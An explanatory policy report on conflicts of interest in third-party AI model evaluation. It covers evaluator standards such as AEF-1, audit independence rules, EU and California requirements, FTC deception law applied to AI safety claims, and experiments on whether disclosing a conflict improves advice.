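AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part. SecureBio asks developers for a model close to the one they will release and for a version without safeguards, and states in its report if the access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a finding removed because it is unfavourable.

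SecureBio has further rules that would have prevented the FrontierMath arrangement. It doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, and it withholds some tasks to check for leaks.

Even when evaluators can't be paid according to their results, they still have a reason to please a client who might hire them again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites the Forum's newer conditions for evaluators who work inside a lab, under which they should also avoid "significant commercial ties" to the lab. Accenture would find that condition hard to meet at Anthropic because of its business with Claude.

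Financial auditors face much stricter rules. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, an American audit firm must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence. Its regulator can fine it or bar it from audit work. No regulator enforces AEF-1, so an evaluator that ignores the standard risks only its reputation.

Academic funding rules have gaps in enforcement, and the disclosures they require can also come too late. NeurIPS asks authors to declare funding in the final paper but to leave it out of the anonymous version that reviewers judge. AI research also spreads long before formal publication. Epoch's paper was public for six weeks without mentioning OpenAI, and a funding statement in a conference version would have appeared long after the o3 score was announced.

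Even prompt disclosure may change little. In a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in 2019, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' conflict of interest disclosures. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the disclosures had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings.

### Shares in the company under audit

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so some evaluators want to ban certain conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them. A former employee who had left the company too recently to lead the audit could still work on a narrow technical part of it. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, who were proposing limits on their own field.

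The ban is limited to lead auditors because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for a lab and received shares in it. Private shares are hard to sell at short notice, so a wider ban would have been unfair as well as impractical. That reason is weaker for Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, but the listing also means that an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a little of the company. A few dollars of Anthropic stock in a pension is unlikely to sway anyone, and the paper leaves such cases for more detailed standards.

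The paper also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on one client, and notes that other professions often cap the fees from any one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly total. An auditor that worked only for frontier labs and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients under a 15% limit and at least ten under a 10% limit. There are barely that many frontier labs, so either the limit for AI has to be higher or auditors have to find other work, which might create its own conflicts of interest.

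### What the EU and the states ask of developers

The EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act since August 2026. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exemption may be easy to claim while so few organisations do this work, although the developer must explain itself to the AI Office. Most of this information goes to the regulator first, and outsiders may see only a summary.

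SB 53 requires more public disclosure. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and says how far third-party evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to say what it paid them, so it could name an evaluator that it funded entirely and still comply. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that told Californians its model posed no serious danger when its own tests showed otherwise could face a penalty from the state's attorney general.

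None of these government rules would have applied to FrontierMath, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure catastrophic risk. AEF-1 might have applied if Epoch had adopted it, although AEF-1 governs evaluations and Epoch's main failure occurred while it was building the test. An older rule about advertising fits the case most closely.

### How consumer law reaches safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy since 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any factual claim at the time it makes it.

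That last requirement makes specific safety claims risky. A developer that advertises that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests needs test results supporting that figure before the advertisement runs. A claim that a model is "trustworthy" is probably too vague to check. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text.

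The FTC's guides on endorsements include a hypothetical example that resembles FrontierMath. A drug company pays an outside organisation to study its product, and the organisation designs and runs the study. If the company then advertises the results as the organisation's findings, it should disclose that it paid, because the payment could affect how much weight consumers give them. FrontierMath differs in that OpenAI ran the December test itself and never presented the score as Epoch's finding. But OpenAI's audience could reasonably have given the score more weight because an outside group had written the questions.

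The FTC has enforced this principle against at least one AI company. In 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. The FTC said the company had also presented paid reviews as independent opinions.

In October 2026 the FTC turned to the frontier labs. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency had begun investigating possible consumer protection violations that summer and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* adds that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas are demands for information, and neither company has been found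 to have deceived anyone. The government isn't disinterested either, since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it tends to seek an order and then penalise any breach. Its authority mostly covers for-profit businesses, which leaves out nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, although state attorneys general can pursue a charity that misleads the public.

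As under securities law, an exaggerated warning is harder to challenge than a false reassurance. The exception is a warning that is really a boast about what the product can do, because the company needs evidence for that claim.

### Whether disclosing a conflict improves the advice

Nearly all these rules assume that readers are better off knowing about a conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students estimated how much money was in each of several jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Other students advised them, and these advisers could examine the jars closely and knew the range in which the values lay.

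The experimenters varied how they paid the advisers and what the estimators knew about it.

| What the adviser earned money for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

An undisclosed conflict of interest raised the average advice by $3.68, while a disclosed one raised it by $7.68. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They made worse estimates and earned less money than estimators who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

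In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found two reasons for the extra bias. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected the other person to discount their advice. Others felt freer to mislead once they had given a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. Showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped somewhat. Readers of FrontierMath scores got a similar comparison in April 2025, when they could see Epoch's score of 10% next to OpenAI's 25%.

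Later experiments have had mixed results. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when investors could pay to punish a dishonest adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved.

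The original experiment is a poor match for AI evaluation in some ways. The student advisers were advising strangers and, unlike METR, had no reputation to lose. A test report contains data that readers can examine, while the estimators were given only a number. But most people who read that an evaluator found a model safe can't judge the data, and they know no better than the estimators did how much to discount the finding for a conflict of interest.

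The experiments suggest that disclosure helps most when it leads evaluators to refuse a conflict of interest, as METR does by refusing money from labs, or when somebody can punish them for abusing one. But evaluators can afford to refuse only if they have other funders. If they don't, a rule that requires only disclosure will probably lead to many conflicts being disclosed but not avoided.

### A check that any reader can repeat

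To see how much a developer discloses, readers can list every outside organisation that a system card names as a tester and look for any statement of how the developer chose and compensated each one. Compensation includes fees, shares, free use of models and other business between the two.

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is good to practise on because researchers have already scored it. It lists METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers and mentions no funding tie for either.

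*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gave this card 0 out of 2 for "integrity", its term for how openly a report explains how evaluators were selected and paid. Of the 20 reports it scored on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, 17 got zero, none got 2, and the average was 0.15. The same reports averaged 1.30 for discussing their limitations, so their writers were willing to admit weaknesses in the tests but rarely said how evaluators were paid.

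A zero doesn't mean the money was improper. METR's own report on o1 also got zero, although METR had accepted no fee and saying so would have made it look better.

Practice may have improved since then, which readers can check in newer cards. If a card doesn't state whether the developer paid for an evaluation, the evaluator's own report may. SecureBio, for instance, published a report on GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI, and its policy is to state in every such report whether the developer paid.
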